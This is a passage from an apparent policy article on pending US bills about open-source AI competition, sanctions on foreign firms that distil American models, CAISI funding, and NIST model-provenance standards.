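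Two other proposals deal with competition and copying. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a measure to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. A bill from Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly distil American models and consider sanctions against them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). If the government sanctioned a developer, some companies may already have downloaded its models for free, so Congress would need to specify whether they may keep using their copies.

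The bill that would fund CAISI could help adopters of any country's models, but it is part of a wider dispute over AI regulation. Democrats have criticised its provisions overriding other AI laws, while Republicans argue that regulation could harm innovation. A separate bill for CAISI's budget might win more support.

Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Without waiting for Congress, NIST can use its existing powers to publish a standard for recording a model's origin, and federal buyers can ask for the exact base model and file hashes in their next contracts.
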